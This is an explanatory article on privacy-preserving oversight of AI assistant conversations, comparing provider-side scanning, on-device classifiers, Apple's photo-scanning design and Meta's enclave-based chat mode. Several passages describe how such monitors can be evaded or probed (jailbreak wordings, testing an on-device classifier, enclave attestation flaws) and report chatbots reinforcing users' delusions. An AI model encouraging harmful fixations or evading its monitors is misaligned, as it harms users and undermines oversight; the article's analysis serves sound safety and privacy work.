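# Privacy-preserving oversight of AI assistant conversations through local monitoring

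## What is local monitoring of AI conversations, and what is it for?

Local monitoring of AI conversations uses software on a person's own phone or computer to check their conversations with an AI assistant and flag any that look dangerous. An AI assistant is a conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, and its provider is the company that runs it. The large providers already check conversations on their own servers, where their software and sometimes their staff can read the text. If the checking moved to the device, a provider might learn that something was wrong without reading everything else. The worry is that software able to read private conversations and report on them is a surveillance tool, even on a device the person owns.

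Providers train their assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the training ("jailbreaks"). *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that companies therefore also need to monitor use, so that they can cut someone off at the first signs of misuse. Its gravest examples are the design of deadly viruses and attacks on critical infrastructure. In practice, companies monitor for much more, including threats, fraud, child abuse imagery and self-harm.

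### How providers check conversations today

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with automated tools scanning users' messages and behaviour. Some are safety classifiers, models that score text for harmful content or intent. Others do hash matching, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. When a tool flags a conversation, a trained reviewer looks at the flagged part, the text around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer investigation or find a violation, in which case OpenAI may ban all of the user's accounts. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation points to an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, even if the user hasn't specified all three of a target, a method and a time.

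*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, a parent with a linked account gets an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. At the end of October, OpenAI announced safeguards that will also let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence.

A referral is a provider's decision to pass a flagged conversation to the police or another authority. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of the conversations behind the referrals, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has failed to make at least one referral it should have made. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that its chief executive,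 Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, the scene of a mass shooting, for not alerting police to an account the company had banned.

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text it reads along with the user's messages, to steer its answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering at all. Some harms show up only in aggregate, such as an influence operation spread over many requests that each look harmless. To detect these, Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level concerns.

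According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total includes bans for breaches of its terms and for use from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of dangerous conversations. Roughly one in ten appeals succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to how many of the roughly eleven million unappealed bans were mistaken.

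Child-safety reports are a cleaner measure. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material. OpenAI sent 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's reports and a classifier that detects previously uncatalogued images accounted for 2,018, so most of Anthropic's reports came from recognising known files. A monitor of conversations would spend most of its time on a different task, working out whether someone who writes about violence means it.

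Google's reviewers read a subset of conversations with Gemini. Users can keep future chats from being used to improve products by switching off a setting or opening a temporary chat, but safety review continues, and human reviewers may see the text. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It keeps chats that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. ChatGPT and Claude keep temporary chats for 30 days, according to *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

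All this checking needs a readable copy of the conversation, which can also be used for other purposes. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes four ways such a copy can escape the user's control: the provider refers it to the police, a government demands it, a litigant obtains it, or a thief steals it. In December 2025, a Manhattan federal court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright case twenty million user chats, the great majority from people with no part in the dispute. The hope is that local monitoring could allow some checking without that central copy.

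### Where the idea of scanning on the device comes from

The idea of local monitoring comes from a long dispute over encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the communicating endpoints decrypt messages, so the company carrying them cannot read them. This protects messages from thieves and government demands at the company's end, but also prevents the company from scanning them on its servers. According to *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), governments first tried to restrict encryption devices and then to require back doors, and most democracies had effectively dropped both ideas by the end of the twentieth century.

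Client-side scanning gets around encryption by checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone else has specified. Law-enforcement and intelligence agencies had been lobbying for it since 2018, according to the 2021 version of *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues), and Apple proposed the first concrete design that year. The later version of the paper, by fourteen security specialists, criticizes client-side scanning because it "acts against the user", whereas antivirus programs and ad blockers scan a device to protect its owner.

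Monitoring AI conversations differs from monitoring messages in two ways. First, a messaging company carries words between other people, while an assistant's provider is one of the two parties to the conversation. Encrypting the connection between a user and an ordinary cloud assistant keeps eavesdroppers out, but the provider's computers can still read the text because the model needs it in readable form to respond. Second, scanning for abuse images can use lists of known files, but no such list exists for dangerous conversations. Except for uploaded pictures, a monitor of AI chats therefore has to rely mainly on classifiers, which Abelson and colleagues consider usually the best way to filter text.

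### Five steps from a message to a report

Any monitoring system, on a server or on a phone, can be broken into the same chain:

1. Content is what the monitor examines. It might be one message, a whole conversation or months of them, and it might include the assistant's replies or leave them out.
2. The detector is the tool that examines the content: a hash matcher, a keyword list, a safety classifier. Someone has to compile the list or train the classifier, and that someone is rarely the user.
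3. The decision turns the detector's output into a yes or a no. A classifier typically produces a score, so somebody has to set the threshold. A second model or a human reviewer may also have a say.
4. The flag is the output when the answer is yes. It can be as small as a single bit or as large as the full transcript.
5. The recipient is whoever learns of the flag: the user, a parent, an employer, the provider, the police.

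A novelist might ask an assistant how long a certain poison takes to work. If a classifier on the provider's server flagged the question as suspicious, a reviewer would open the conversation, find three chapters of a murder mystery and dismiss the flag, and the only harm to the novelist would be that a stranger had read her draft.

The detector could instead run on her phone. In the general design that Abelson and colleagues describe, the company installs it through ordinary software updates. A suspected match probably then goes to a server for a second automated scan, and perhaps to a human after that. So a "local" monitor may be only partly local, and in this version the stranger may still see the draft.

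In some variants, the phone only warns its owner or alerts a parent. Abelson and colleagues argue that their criticisms apply no matter who gets the notification. Their argument is persuasive about the software as a whole, since a later update could redirect the reports, but less so about any particular flag. A warning that appears only on the novelist's screen gives nobody any new information about her.

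### Checking the user and checking the assistant

Monitoring can mean checking whether the user is planning an attack, writing malware or close to suicide. It can also mean checking, on the user's behalf, whether the assistant has manipulated them, encouraged a delusion, given harmful advice or, if it can act on a computer, done something nobody asked for. Providers tend to combine these aims. Human reviewers of Gemini chats judge whether the assistant's responses were inaccurate or harmful, and Google also has chats reviewed to find users who break its rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a new monitoring scheme for business customers in September 2026, cited the potential for "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior".

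On a device, the difference matters a great deal because the owner has opposite interests in the two cases. An owner with bad intentions has reason to disable a monitor that checks users. A monitor that checks the assistant is closer to antivirus software, because the owner wants it to work and is the natural person to receive its flags. A company other than the provider might also supply this monitor, which would help because a provider grading its own assistant has a stake in the result.

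The same conversation can call for both kinds of check. Futurism has reported on cases in which ChatGPT reinforced delusional fixations that fuelled stalking, harassment and domestic violence. A monitor that read only the user's messages in such a chat would detect a threatening person, but it would also need ChatGPT's replies to detect that the product was encouraging that person. Rijo describes a criminal case that raised this issue, in which police arrested a Brazilian farmer over an alleged plan to kill his son, after OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his queries without ChatGPT's replies.

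Self-harm fits neither description neatly, because there the person under examination is also the person the check is meant to protect.

### When the device makes a difference

It is easy to hear "on the device" as another way of saying "private". For most people's use of AI today that would be a mistake. Most AI tools run in the cloud, as EFF explains, and the company behind a cloud tool may collect, store and read whatever the user does with it. Put a local monitor in front of such an assistant and the provider still receives every word. The user has gained no privacy and has acquired a second reader. (A monitor that checks the assistant might be worth having anyway, but for protection, which is a different benefit.)

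Knowing where the logs are stored also does little to establish whether monitoring is local. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of business customers' data with its Fable 5 model, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. Under a scheme it announced in September, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, and their flags go to the customer's staff. The Stack noted that Anthropic still requires the monitoring, but customers gain control over how and where the data is stored.

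OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a comparable system in August. The recipient is instead OpenAI itself, which gets a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Both arrangements benefit the customer, which is a bank or a law firm. But in Anthropic's version, the employer can hold the logs and receives the flags, and employees who use the assistant may well like that less than having a distant AI company do it.

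Local checking adds privacy only if nobody else can already read the conversation. This is the case when a provider has given up its own access, as Meta did in May 2026 with a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its assistant inside hardware Meta cannot see into. Christakis welcomes that design but points out that a provider unable to see a conversation also cannot step in to prevent harm. A monitor on the phone could restore some of the checking without handing over the text. How much surveillance it would also restore depends on the flag and who receives it.

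The condition also holds when the assistant itself runs on the device, which is then the only place where a check can happen. People can already run AI models on an ordinary modern computer with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. In 2025, de Mello Barreto warned that a shift to local models would put conversations beyond providers' reach unless someone retrieved the device.

Hybrid assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Gemini on Google's Pixel phones, handle what they can on the device and send harder requests to the cloud, so the condition can hold for one question and fail for the next. EFF suggests checking whether a feature runs on the device by turning off the internet connection and seeing if it still works.

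Even where the condition holds, a monitor on one device has access to fewer conversations than a server. It could keep its owner's whole history, which is enough to detect a plan that one person develops over weeks. But Anthropic said it retained data because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. If a group splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces across forty accounts on forty laptops, no single laptop holds enough evidence for its monitor to flag.

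## How would a monitor on the device work?

The most fully specified client-side scanning system is one that Apple announced in August 2021 but never launched. Before uploading photos to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store, iPhones and iPads would have checked them against a list of known child abuse images. Only some of the protections in that design would carry over to AI conversations.

### Apple's design for photos

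Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a process that starts with a program called NeuralHash, which turns each image into a number, or fingerprint. Slightly cropping a photo, resizing it or converting it to black and white leaves the number unchanged, while a different picture should produce a different number. NeuralHash tests only whether two files show the same picture and has no model of what abuse looks like. If two unrelated images happen to share a fingerprint, the system treats them as the same image, as the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out.

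Apple could not legally hold the abuse images, so it had to accept fingerprints from child-safety organisations without seeing the original pictures. In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) assumed that fingerprints of other pictures might end up on the list, by mistake or because someone had coerced an organisation. It would therefore keep only fingerprints that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. The list would ship inside the operating system, identical for every user, and Apple would publish a checksum so that owners and auditors could detect if the list had been replaced.

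The comparison has to hide innocent photos from Apple and the contents of the list from the phone's owner. Apple's solution was private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In this version, only Apple gets the result. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the mathematics, which uses points that anyone can add together or multiply by a number, but nobody can feasibly work out the number from the product.

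1. Apple picks a secret number, α. For each fingerprint x on the list, it calculates a point H(x) and stores αH(x) in a table that goes onto every phone. It also publishes αg, where g is a fixed public point.
2. When the phone uploads a photo with fingerprint y, it calculates H(y) and looks up the table entry P where a match would be. (Each fingerprint has two possible places in the table, so the phone does this twice.)
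3. The phone picks two random numbers, β and γ, and calculates Q = βH(y) + γg and S = βP + γ(αg).
4. It sends Q to Apple, along with a message that it has locked using S as the key.

If the photo is on the list, P is αH(y) and S equals αQ. Apple has α, so it can calculate S and open the message. If the photo is not on the list, S is a random point and Apple cannot calculate it. The phone cannot distinguish the two cases because, as far as cryptographers know, it is infeasible to recognise αH(y) without knowing α. The owner therefore cannot find out the result, even though the matching runs on the phone.

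The locked message is part of a "safety voucher" that the phone uploads with every photo. The voucher also contains a low-resolution copy of the photo, encrypted with a second key that covers the whole account. Opening the locked message gives Apple one share of that account key. Threshold secret sharing splits the key so that a set number of shares recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. If the threshold were two, the shares could be points on a straight line, since two points determine the line but one leaves its direction unknown. Apple's scheme uses more complicated curves, which take more points to determine, and each matching photo supplies one point.

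Apple could still have counted the messages it managed to open, and even that count would have been damaging information about a person. To hide the number of real matches, the phone mixes in synthetic vouchers, which Apple can open like real matches but which contain random shares. Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, of which 25 are real and 70 are synthetic. Because 25 is below the threshold of 30, Apple could not work out how many of the 95 were real. Once the real matches pass the threshold, a decoding algorithm separates them from the synthetic ones, and Apple can decrypt only the copies of the matching photos.

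Apple expected to set the first threshold at 30 images. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches in 100 million photos that did not show abuse, and none in about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million photos. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one. On that assumption, Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion (in its shorter summary, it gives this as a yearly figure).

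When an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, unrelated fingerprint to filter out images doctored to fool NeuralHash. Apple's reviewers would then look at the remaining copies. If they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the user could appeal. The reviewers were also a safeguard against a corrupted list. If someone had added a political cartoon to the list, accounts with copies of it would have been reported only if Apple's reviewers had gone along with it.

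### Why Apple dropped the plan

According to *Crypto in Context*, few people questioned Apple's security proofs, and the critics had other objections. Apple paused its plan to scan iCloud photos, then cancelled it in December 2022. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," the company said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo*.

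Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after a campaign group called the Heat Initiative asked it to revive the scheme. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. It also feared that a tool built to find one kind of content would lead to demands to search for other kinds, including text in encrypted messages and signs of political activity. It pointed out that scanning on other platforms had already caught innocent parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

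The second reason nearly reverses Apple's position in 2021, when part of its defence against such demands was a promise to refuse them. The third is a weak objection to Apple's own design, because a system that recognises known images would almost never flag a new photo of somebody's baby. It is a much stronger objection to the classifiers needed for conversations, which have to assess new material.

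Apple dropped the scanner that would have reported to it but kept Communication Safety, which it had announced at the same time. This feature uses a classifier on the device to detect nudity in pictures that a child is about to send or view, and warns the child. In the original design, parents of children under 13 could also choose to be notified, without being sent the picture, if the child went ahead after two warnings. By 2023, Apple had turned the feature on by default for all child accounts and extended it to video. Apple receives neither the pictures nor a report.

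### What changes when the content is a conversation

Private set intersection can test whether two fingerprints are equal, and very little else. That is no use for a threat, which can take any wording. In principle, a phone and a server could run a classifier jointly, without the server reading the text or the phone's owner obtaining the model. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, judged this too expensive for immediate use. (Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, though their paper was not government policy.)

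The practical alternative is to run the classifier openly on the phone. With some effort, the owner can then find out the verdict on any message and try other wordings, which Apple's blinded list was meant to prevent. But outside researchers can also test the model on their own phones, whereas nobody can read a blinded list.

Threshold secret sharing would still work, because it needs only a yes or a no for each item. A phone could attach a voucher to every conversation it flagged, and the provider could open the vouchers once there were thirty. But the threshold would protect people less well than in Apple's design. Apple's calculation depended on false matches being rare and independent, whereas a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes about the same person. A novelist who asks about poisons for a murder mystery would set it off whenever she worked on the book, and could reach thirty false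 flags within a couple of months.

### What small classifiers can do

The monitor's quality depends on how well a model small enough to run on a phone can identify harmful text. Researchers usually measure this with an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that the model catches. A perfect classifier scores 100.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Many larger classifiers write out their verdict word by word, but this one takes in the text and a list of possible labels together and scores every label in one pass. It averaged 87.7 on five sets of prompts. The best of the larger models, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4, and a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta averaged 82.5. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports a similarly small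 gap between model sizes, with a score of 88.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 88.8 for one with 26 billion. The smaller model takes its rules as text each time it runs, which is convenient but lets whoever supplies the text change what the model looks for.

These averages somewhat overstate how well the models would perform in practice. Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported an average of 88.1 on English prompts for the smallest version of its Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for text that one service might allow and another forbid. This label can be counted as a flag or not, and the 88.1 average uses whichever choice scored better on each test. A real monitor would have to settle on one, and either choice alone averages about 85. The results also vary greatly with the material.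 With "controversial" counted as a flag, the model scored 99.0 on a set of unambiguous safety tests but 65.1 on ToxicChat. *Defensive M2S* (2026) notes that ToxicChat consists of real exchanges between users and a chatbot, which is the kind of material a local monitor would have to judge.

Small models also do worse on an assistant's replies than on users' prompts, which is a problem for a monitor meant to check the assistant on the user's behalf. Qwen's smallest model averaged 82.0 on replies. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own compact models, which are also weaker in languages other than English. However, they took only 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 for a well-known larger classifier.

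Few of these results come from actual phones, but Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, ran a small classifier on three, the oldest a Samsung S21. It took about 135 milliseconds per prompt, too short a delay for most people to notice. On the researchers' own test set, it was right 97.75% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.92% of harmless prompts, a rate that would produce a great many false flags among ordinary users. It was designed to stop small on-device models from answering harmful questions, and it judged each prompt in isolation.

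A phone can run a bigger model, but slowly. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) compressed a 2-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per parameter, or roughly a gigabyte, and ran it on a current phone chip. The model monitors an AI agent operating apps on its owner's behalf, rather than a chat, and checks each tap before it happens. The median check took 4.7 seconds. The model stopped 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. That is a long delay before every tap, but a monitor that only flags chats could run in the background.

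#### Topic and intent

A monitor can detect a frightening subject more easily than a dangerous person. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested a 0.3-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms breaks a particular article of the criminal law. Without special training, the model flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions, or 35.7%. After training on questions similar to those in the test, it flagged one. That training also lowered the model's accuracy on a broader safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general examples back in. A company could train a monitor in the same way to handle crime novels and history essays, but it would have to think of each kind of innocent user in advance.

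#### Many turns

A user's intent often emerges over several messages. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) includes dialogues that become unsafe only after several harmless turns, and found that assistants often handled the early questions well but failed to adjust as the conversation escalated. It concluded that a model needs to keep a running estimate of risk. Several small classifiers accept a whole dialogue as input, but *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that there are no published measures of how Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and similar systems perform over a full conversation.

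A small model with limited memory, as on a phone, can also process only a short stretch of text at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their model rewrite a short note at every step. The note records what the user has authorised, anything suspicious and which tasks are complete. In one of their examples, the agent looks up a phone number at step two and selects the wrong recipient for a payment at step six. By step nine, when the payment is about to go through, the model no longer has access to step two, but the note still contains the correct number.

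A conversation monitor could keep a similar note on the phone, with a running list of the most worrying things a person had said. This list would probably reveal more than any single chat, and a thief, a jealous partner or the police could find it.

To save time and battery, a phone could run a small classifier on every message and a larger one only on the messages the small one flags. Ash, a mental-health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), already works this way, though not necessarily on the device. A fast model flags any message that might be about suicide, and a slower one checks the flagged messages. If the slower model confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

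### App, browser or operating system

The simplest place for a monitor is the assistant's own app, where it can read both sides of the conversation in order without needing to read anything else. But it covers only that assistant, and the user can switch to another.

A browser extension could check any assistant that the user opens on a web page. It would miss assistants used through apps, and it is easy to tamper with. Levy and Robinson considered a browser-only system trivial to modify, but thought it might be hard to modify an app on a modern, high-end phone without the service noticing.

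A monitor in the operating system has the widest reach, and it may be the only option for a model that someone runs on their own laptop, since there is no provider's app to put a monitor in. The operating system can either offer a checking service to which apps submit text or read the screen itself. Apple offers a similar checking service for nudity. Its classifier is part of the operating system, so everyone with the same version has the same classifier, and developers of other communication apps can use it. Zhang and colleagues' model reads the screen, using a screenshot and a structured description of what is displayed, which works with any app. The screen contents stay on the phone, but they could include a banking app or messages from friends who never agreed to be monitored. For conversations with an assistant, a service that receives only the chat seems clearly better, though it depends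 on the app's developer choosing to use it.

### What leaves the device

Once the monitor has flagged a conversation, the phone has five options for what to send. From least to most exposure, they are:

1. **Nothing.** A warning appears on the owner's screen and the phone sends no report. Communication Safety works this way for most users.
2. **A count.** The phone sends a number, such as how many conversations it flagged this month. Pooled over millions of people, this could tell a provider how common a problem is. Next to a name, it is already a mark against someone, which is why Apple went to the trouble of synthetic vouchers.
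3. **A category.** The phone sends a label. GLiGuard has fourteen kinds of harm to choose from, and Qwen3Guard's categories include "politically sensitive topics" and copyright violation as well as violence. A label of "self-harm" beside a name is close to medical information.
4. **An excerpt.** The phone sends the flagged passage, perhaps with a few messages on either side.
5. **The transcript.** The phone sends everything.

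The less the phone sends, the harder it is for anyone to notice a mistake. If it sends only a label, neither the provider nor the police can check whether the label is right. Levy and Robinson imagined officers receiving a tip that amounts to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", with no evidence attached. They were criticising systems that look only at account data, but a label alone from a phone would be just as useless for getting a warrant.

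An excerpt looks like evidence but may mislead. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained of this when investigators received only one side of the chat. For photos, Apple's compromise was a blurry thumbnail, which is enough to confirm a match but hides some of the detail. Text has no real equivalent. A model could write a summary, but if it had misunderstood the conversation, the summary would be misleading.

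A system can also move between these levels. Under Apple's plan, the company would have received nothing readable until an account passed the threshold, after which it would have received pictures. Levy and Robinson suggested letting the user decide.

### The case for warning the user first

Levy and Robinson make the strongest argument for putting a language model on the device in their discussion of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust online to abuse them. They proposed that, on an encrypted service, a language model on the child's phone look for signs of grooming and, if it finds them, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation to the company's moderators. The suspected adult gets no warning, and nothing leaves the phone unless the child agrees.

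The phone responds more strongly as the danger increases. If the adult is careful and the early messages are ambiguous, the phone only records that the conversation may be risky. If the child is about to send a nude picture, a second classifier triggers a prompt to reconsider. If the language turns coercive or threatening, the phone cuts off contact unless the child chooses to restore it, and shows a stronger prompt to make a report.

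Levy and Robinson would let the phone report without asking the user in only a few situations, such as a highly reliable match with a known abuse image, or an adult making immediate plans to meet a child. They warned that even then, too many mistaken reports would swamp the moderators and expose innocent people.

The proposal avoids several of the usual objections to client-side scanning. The monitor serves the phone's user, who has no reason to disable it, so it hardly matters if the abuser has tampered with the one on his own phone. Researchers can test the model. Because a report includes the conversation, moderators can check it and the police can act on it.

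Its main weakness is that it relies on people to respond. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that many abused children never report, out of shame or fear or because they do not realise what is happening, and that people learn to ignore frequent warnings. Some evidence suggests that warnings reach a few of the right people. When a British charity and the owner of several pornography sites showed a deterrent message to users who searched for child abuse material, nearly 22,000 clicked through to the charity's website within about two months. Levy and Robinson had no detailed figures on what happened next, and thought such messages worked on only a small proportion of people. They also worried about false alarms, because a mistaken warning to one teenager about another is in effect an accusation of something terrible against an innocent person.

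This approach transfers very well to AI assistants when the assistant is the source of the danger. A user whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion is in the same position as the child, except that someone deep in a delusion may not believe the warning. A false alarm is also less harmful than in the original setting, because it accuses a product rather than a classmate.

If the user is the source of the danger, most of the argument no longer holds, because there is no second person to warn. Levy and Robinson saw no sense in alerting a suspected groomer, and someone planning an attack will not report himself. The remaining options are a deterrent message or an automatic report, and Levy and Robinson reserved automatic reports for very reliable signals. A match with a known image can be that reliable, but no text classifier described here comes close.

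### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose a man called Martin has separated from his wife and talks most evenings to an assistant on his phone, in a mode the provider cannot read. On the first evening, he asks for help with a message about seeing their daughter. On the fourth, he asks what legally counts as stalking. On the sixth, he asks whether a phone on a shared family plan reveals its location. On the ninth, he asks how to find out which school a child has recently joined. By then, the assistant has agreed with him many times that his wife is being cruel.

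The monitor is part of the app and uses a small classifier to score each of Martin's messages. His question about stalking scores highest because of its vocabulary, while his question about schools scores very low. If the monitor judged each message separately, it would flag Martin for asking what the law allows and miss the question about schools, which should cause concern.

This monitor also keeps a running note, which by the ninth evening includes the separation, the phone's location and the school. Together, these details trigger the larger model, which takes several seconds to review the recent messages and the assistant's replies. It produces two verdicts: Martin may be trying to track down someone who is avoiding him, and the assistant has been encouraging his grievance.

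With the most private setting, Martin sees a warning that covers both points and suggests a family mediator. He might take the advice or close the app. If the phone sends a count, the provider learns that something happened but cannot act on it. If it sends the category "stalking", the provider can suspend his account but cannot tell whether the label is right. If it sends an excerpt with the question about schools, the excerpt would look damning.

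In a message from the fifth evening, Martin says that a court has given him weekends with his daughter and that his wife moved away without telling him. A reviewer who read this in the transcript might well dismiss the flag, but would have only Martin's word for the court order, and a man hunting his wife might have typed the same thing.

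## Could a sealed server do the checking instead?

The main alternative to a monitor on the phone is for the provider to run the assistant and check conversations in a sealed part of its own server that its staff cannot see into. A server can run a far larger classifier than a phone can, and users cannot take it apart.

The sealed part is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor isolates it from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so even an administrator with full control of the server should be unable to read its contents. Apple and Google already run some AI features this way. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (13 May 2026) announced Incognito Chat, a mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app that extends the idea to whole conversations with an assistant. WhatsApp already encrypted messages between people from end to end, but until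 then anything a user typed to Meta AI reached the company in readable form.

### How Incognito Chat works

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing, which Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) first presented as a way to summarise people's messages without giving Meta access to them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a design paper that the company last updated in October 2026, gives the details. Suppose Martin, the separated father, uses Incognito Chat to ask how to find out which school a child has joined.

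1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without saying whose.
2. The phone encrypts a connection request and sends it to a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see Martin's internet address but cannot read the request. It strips out the address and forwards the rest to Meta, which picks a server without knowing who is asking.
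3. Before sending any of the conversation, the phone sends that server a random number and asks it to prove what software it is running. The server's processor, made by AMD, signs a report that covers the random number, an encryption key and fingerprints of the software. This is remote attestation. The phone checks AMD's signature, and also checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded the fingerprints in a log. If anything fails to match, the phone sends nothing.
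4. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the conversation.
5. The enclave decrypts the text and passes it to the language model and to any safety classifiers, which run in enclaves too. Meta disguises the traffic to the classifiers, since even the size of a message could give away a verdict.
6. The enclave encrypts the answer, or the refusal, and sends it back to the phone.
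7. The enclave keeps nothing. If Martin asks a follow-up question, his phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

Two kinds of information can still get out. Some features connect the phone directly to the server Meta has picked, which may show Meta the user's internet address, though not the text. Web searches also leave the enclave unencrypted, with up to five queries of up to 100 characters each per question. Meta does not attach the user's identity to them, and users can turn searching off, but a query with a child's name and home town would still reveal a good deal.

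Meta has published little about the classifiers. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) lists Llama Guard 2 and two other tools, but it cites a Meta post about Llama 3, an earlier model than the one behind Incognito Chat. The design paper mentions only that some models may classify their inputs. Meta logs fingerprints of its models, prompts and thresholds, but keeps the models and prompts private. An outsider could find out that Meta had replaced a classifier, but not what the new one was meant to detect. Researchers can send prompts to Incognito Chat and see what it refuses, which is much less than they could do with a classifier on their own phones.

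### How well the seal holds

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing. One was Trail of Bits, whose review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), took twelve weeks of work and identified 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm later explained some of these in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In one case, the server loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message to another machine, and the phone's checks would still have passed. In another, the attestation report did not yet include the phone's random number, so anyone who broke into one enclave could have kept its report and reused it indefinitely on a fake server.

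Meta fixed both problems. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unresolved. Christakis and Swire write that it remedied all eight serious issues, which slightly overstates what it did. One of those serious issues was the lack of reproducible builds. Reproducible builds would let an outsider compile the source code and get exactly the fingerprint in the log. Without them, attestation can show that a server is running the software Meta logged, but not that the software does what Meta says it does. Trail of Bits credits Meta with progress here but says full reproducibility is still a challenge.

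The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the service that summarises WhatsApp messages. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, and the other five were low-risk or informational. The reviewers confirmed that the service does not keep user data after processing it. They also wrote that users still have to trust Meta to hide nothing malicious in the closed-source parts, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare.

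Both firms did this work in 2025, before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Their reports are good evidence about the underlying system, but neither firm tested the chat product or its safety checks.

Hardware is another weak point. According to the blog post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, researchers have broken the AMD and Nvidia protections that Meta relies on with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacks required physical access to the machine, and Meta's routing means that someone who tampered with one server would see whichever conversations landed there but could not pick out Martin's. These limits are less reassuring if the concern is Meta itself, which owns the building and so has physical access to the servers.

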